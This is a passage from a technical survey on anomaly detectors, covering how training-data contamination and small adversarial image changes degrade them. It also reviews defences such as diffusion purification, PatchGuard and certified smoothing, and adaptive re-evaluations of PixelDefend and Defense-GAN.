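*Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) mixed attacks into the ordinary KDD99 traffic used for training. With 12% contamination, F1 scores fell from 0.938 to 0.699 for an autoencoder and to 0.407 for DAGMM. DAGMM fits its Gaussian mixture to both the attacks and the ordinary traffic, which can leave some ordinary traffic in low-density regions.

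Contamination harms other detectors much less. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018) looks for unusual jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, and treats jets from top quarks as the anomalies. Performance declined only gradually as the share of anomalies in the training data rose to 10%. With 10% contamination, a convolutional autoencoder caught about 10% of the anomalies while flagging 1% of the ordinary jets. If 10% of 100,000 jets were anomalies, it would flag about 1,000 anomalies and 900 ordinary jets, so more than half of its alarms would be real.

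The training procedure can also affect how much contamination harms a detector. Berg and colleagues found that contamination lowered f-AnoGAN's AUROC on videos of cells but did not lower the AUROC of their own detector, whose generator and encoder are trained together. In *Serial-OE* (2025), a study of machine sounds, every method got worse as contamination rose. Labelling about 80 seconds of the contaminating recordings and training on them as anomalies could instead have improved the main detector's score by nearly 5%.

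Contamination also affects the threshold. If 2% of the calibration inputs are anomalies with the highest scores, a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal inputs will miss about half of similar anomalies.

### Removing suspects from the training data

One remedy is to score the training data, remove the most suspicious inputs and train again. The detector DUAD does this, and *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* suggests that the remaining data is nearly clean.

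Rare normal inputs can also look suspicious. A defence against contamination would delete or down-weight the rare training windows that Saravanan and colleagues weighted more heavily. Without labels, an engineer has to guess which treatment is right.

Many contamination-resistant detectors also require the share of anomalies in the training data as an input, though a wrong value may do little harm. In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) gave such detectors incorrect shares on six datasets and found that performance did not fall and sometimes improved.

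*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) does not need the figure. Its method tracks how closely an autoencoder reconstructs each training input during early training. It then removes inputs whose reconstructions improve in an unusual way, and any detector can train on the rest. Stopping training early relies on a similar idea, that a network learns common patterns before rare ones, but it would also leave rare normal inputs poorly reconstructed, causing false alarms.

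#### Using known anomalies against unknown ones

Kimura and Yanagihara (2018), in *Anomaly Detection Using GANs for Visual Inspection in Noisy Training Data*, assume that a factory already has some abnormal images. They train the discriminator to reject these along with the generated ones. Ideally, the generator's distribution $p_g$ then satisfies

$$\gamma\,p_g + (1-\gamma)\,p_{an} = p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the distribution of the contaminated training data, $p_{an}$ is that of the known abnormal images, and $\gamma$ is a weight. If 5% of the training data come from $p_{an}$ and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the solution for $p_g$ is exactly the normal data.

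Kimura and Yanagihara set $\gamma$ to 0.1. At this value, the equation has a solution only if abnormal images make up at least 90% of the training data. The method can still work without a solution, because the optimal generator then produces no abnormal images.

Kimura and Yanagihara tested their method on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of objects, with one, three or five categories treated as normal. Its F1 scores were 0.977, 0.963 and 0.945, compared with 0.956, 0.915 and 0.887 for AnoGAN. But AnoGAN cannot use labelled abnormal images. They also did not vary the amount of contamination, so the results don't show how much the method can tolerate.

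### Small changes that reverse the ranking

A person can also manipulate a detector after training by altering an input so slightly that nobody notices. Researchers test this by changing each pixel value by no more than a set limit, such as 2/255, which is less than 1% of the brightness range. They usually alter anomalies to lower their scores and normal inputs to raise theirs, then recompute the AUROC, which drops to 0 if the ranking is completely reversed.

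The table combines MVTec AD results from two studies. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) limited changes to 2/255, while *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) allowed changes of up to 8/255.

| Detector | Approach | Limit | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-GAN | Reconstruction with a GAN | 2/255 | 0.878 | 0 |
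| CFLOW-AD | Normalizing flow on features | 2/255 | 0.960 | 0 |
| FastFlow | Normalizing flow on features | 2/255 | 0.985 | 0.023 |
| AnoDDPM, one-step version | Diffusion with simplex noise | 2/255 | 0.832 | 0.353 |
| AdvRAD | Diffusion with Gaussian noise | 2/255 | 0.939 | 0.811 |
| PatchCore | Feature memory | 8/255 | 0.991 | 0.039 |
| ReContrast | Feature reconstruction | 8/255 | 0.995 | 0.000 |
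| PatchGuard | Training on altered images | 8/255 | 0.881 | 0.711 |

The test is pessimistic because the opponent can alter every input, whereas a smuggler, for example, controls only one suitcase. Even so, the results show that near-perfect detection of ordinary defects gives no protection against deliberate changes.

Keeping the detector secret may not prevent manipulation either. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested detectors that use reconstruction to recognise AI-generated images. Changes to the images, prepared without access to those detectors, cut their accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. Random noise within the same limit often did not, so a test with random noise can't establish that a detector is safe from manipulation.

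### What the defences recover

A diffusion model can remove small manipulations from an image by adding noise and then denoising it. Cao and colleagues first placed such a purifier in front of an existing detector, CFA. With a little noise, the AUROC was 0.932 on unaltered images but only 0.227 on altered ones. With 20 times as many noise steps, it rose to 0.532 on altered images but fell to 0.787 on unaltered ones, because the purifier had started to remove the defects as well.

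Their own detector, AdvRAD, makes use of this problem. It restores the image in a single step from noise level 100 and, like AnoDDPM, scores how much the image changes. Restoration can therefore remove both the manipulation and the defect without hiding the anomaly. But the protection is uneven, and on altered images AdvRAD scored 0.996 for metal grids but only 0.390 for pills.

Another defence is adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples to the training data. It works poorly for most anomaly detectors because they have no anomalies to manipulate during training. When Nafez and colleagues applied it to six existing detectors, the best AUROC on manipulated MVTec AD images was 0.267.

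PatchGuard creates artificial anomalies by distorting part of the object in a normal image. It trains a vision transformer on unmanipulated and manipulated versions of both the normal images and the artificial anomalies. Adding a loss term that makes each patch draw on information from more of the other patches raised the AUROC on manipulated images from 0.607 to 0.711. Across the industrial and medical datasets tested, PatchGuard's AUROC on manipulated images averaged 0.741, compared with 0.209 for the best earlier method.

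PatchGuard gains this protection but is much less accurate than PatchCore on unaltered MVTec AD images, so it is the worse choice where nobody is likely to manipulate the images.

Anomaly detectors built on newer pretrained networks can still fail on deliberately altered images. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.999 on altered images of leather but 0.540 on altered images of hazelnuts, with the same limit of 8/255 on the alterations. The hazelnut figure had a standard deviation of 0.166 over three runs. The detector scored 0.998 on unaltered images of hazelnuts.

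#### Guarantees for very small changes

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter its decision. Cao and colleagues certify AdvRAD with randomized smoothing, which scores many copies of an input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added. If at least a share $p$ of the copies fall on the same side of the threshold, the decision holds for any change shorter than

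$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of a standard Gaussian. If $\sigma$ is 0.125 and $p$ is 90%, $R$ is 0.16. The printed theorem applies this guarantee to the average score, but the reasoning only supports it for the majority decision. A score can exceed the threshold in 60% of copies and still average below it.

With $\sigma$ at 0.125, the certified AUROC for bottles was 0.920 for changes of length 0.1 and zero for changes of length 0.2, where length is the Euclidean distance over the whole image. Changing each of the 196,608 values in a 256 by 256 pixel image by 2/255 gives a length of about 3.5, so the certificates cover much smaller changes than the main test allowed.

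*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) introduced the tabular detector TCCM and includes a theoretical robustness result. In its experiments, manipulation failed to disguise anomalies as normal, but the data were synthetic mixtures of Gaussians.

### Density models as a defence for classifiers

Researchers had hoped that generative models would protect classifiers from manipulation. If altered images lie outside the normal data, a model of that data should be able to recognise or repair them.

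*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) does both with a PixelCNN trained on unaltered images. To flag an image, it ranks the image's likelihood among those of the training images and converts the rank to a p-value, much as a conformal detector does. Changes of up to 8/255 systematically lowered the likelihood, which fits Kim and Yoon's finding that a little noise makes smooth areas much harder to predict. Song and colleagues note that PixelCNN is far better at detecting changes that lower the likelihood than changes that raise it.

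PixelDefend repairs an image by going through it value by value and replacing each one with the most probable value within 16 brightness levels of the original. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues reported that accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 32% to 70%. Both figures are for adversarially trained classifiers, but the kind of adversarial training differed. PixelDefend alone raised the accuracy of an ordinary classifier from 0% to 46%.

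Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the input with the nearest image that a GAN can generate and passes that image to the classifier. It searches for that image's latent code much as AnoGAN does, but from ten random starts. A large distance between the input and the generated image can also indicate manipulation. An attack cut one classifier's accuracy on MNIST digits from 99.7% to 14.1%, and Defense-GAN restored it to 98.9%.

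#### The re-evaluations

Both groups argued that an attack on the whole system would be very difficult. Song and colleagues had tried one for about ten hours without success, and invited others to try. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that the defences had mostly stopped the usual tests from working. When they adapted the test to PixelDefend, accuracy fell to 9%, from the 46% Song and colleagues had reported. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra protection. Of the nine defences they examined, six failed completely and one partially.

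Defense-GAN partially failed, with an accuracy of 55% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues found that its generator can produce images that look like a given digit but fool the classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the remaining protection came from the search's imprecision. A stronger test in the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reduced the accuracy to 3%, or 5% with Defense-GAN's original settings.

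In one type of test in the original Defense-GAN results, the classifier had 98.8% accuracy against attackers who knew everything about the defense, but only 91% to 93% against attackers who had to build a substitute model. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the test with full knowledge must have been inadequate. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a symptom of a faulty evaluation.

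### What an adaptive test requires

Testers design an adaptive test after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues also ask for a precise statement of what the opponent knows and how large a change is allowed. They reject artificial limits on the opponent's computing time, because a defence that only slows an attack doesn't make the model more robust.

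These demands are hard to meet. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states that other researchers quickly show that most proposed defences are incorrect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen more defences and concluded that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation which found that earlier work had also overestimated the gains from purification with diffusion models. Tests of such defences now usually average over the model's random noise, as *NADD* (2026) does with 20 samples. The *NADD* evaluation still uses approximations where the full calculation would take too much computation.

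By this standard, AdvRAD has some of the best evidence among the anomaly detectors. Cao and colleagues ran an adaptive test that averaged over AdvRAD's random noise, and the AUROC on altered VisA images fell from 0.813 to 0.739. PatchGuard scored between 0.692 and 0.748 on MVTec AD under six strong attacks, but these were standard attacks adapted to anomaly detection in general. Both detectors were tested by their own developers, as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were in their first evaluations.

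The detection rates in earlier sections apply only to accidental anomalies. The false-alarm guarantee of conformal p-values doesn't cover normal inputs that someone has altered, because they no longer come from the same process as the calibration data. The contamination results are based on random samples of anomalies, so they may understate the damage from an opponent who chooses which anomalies to plant in the training data. These limits matter little for a factory camera whose images nobody can tamper with, but a great deal for baggage screening or intrusion detection.
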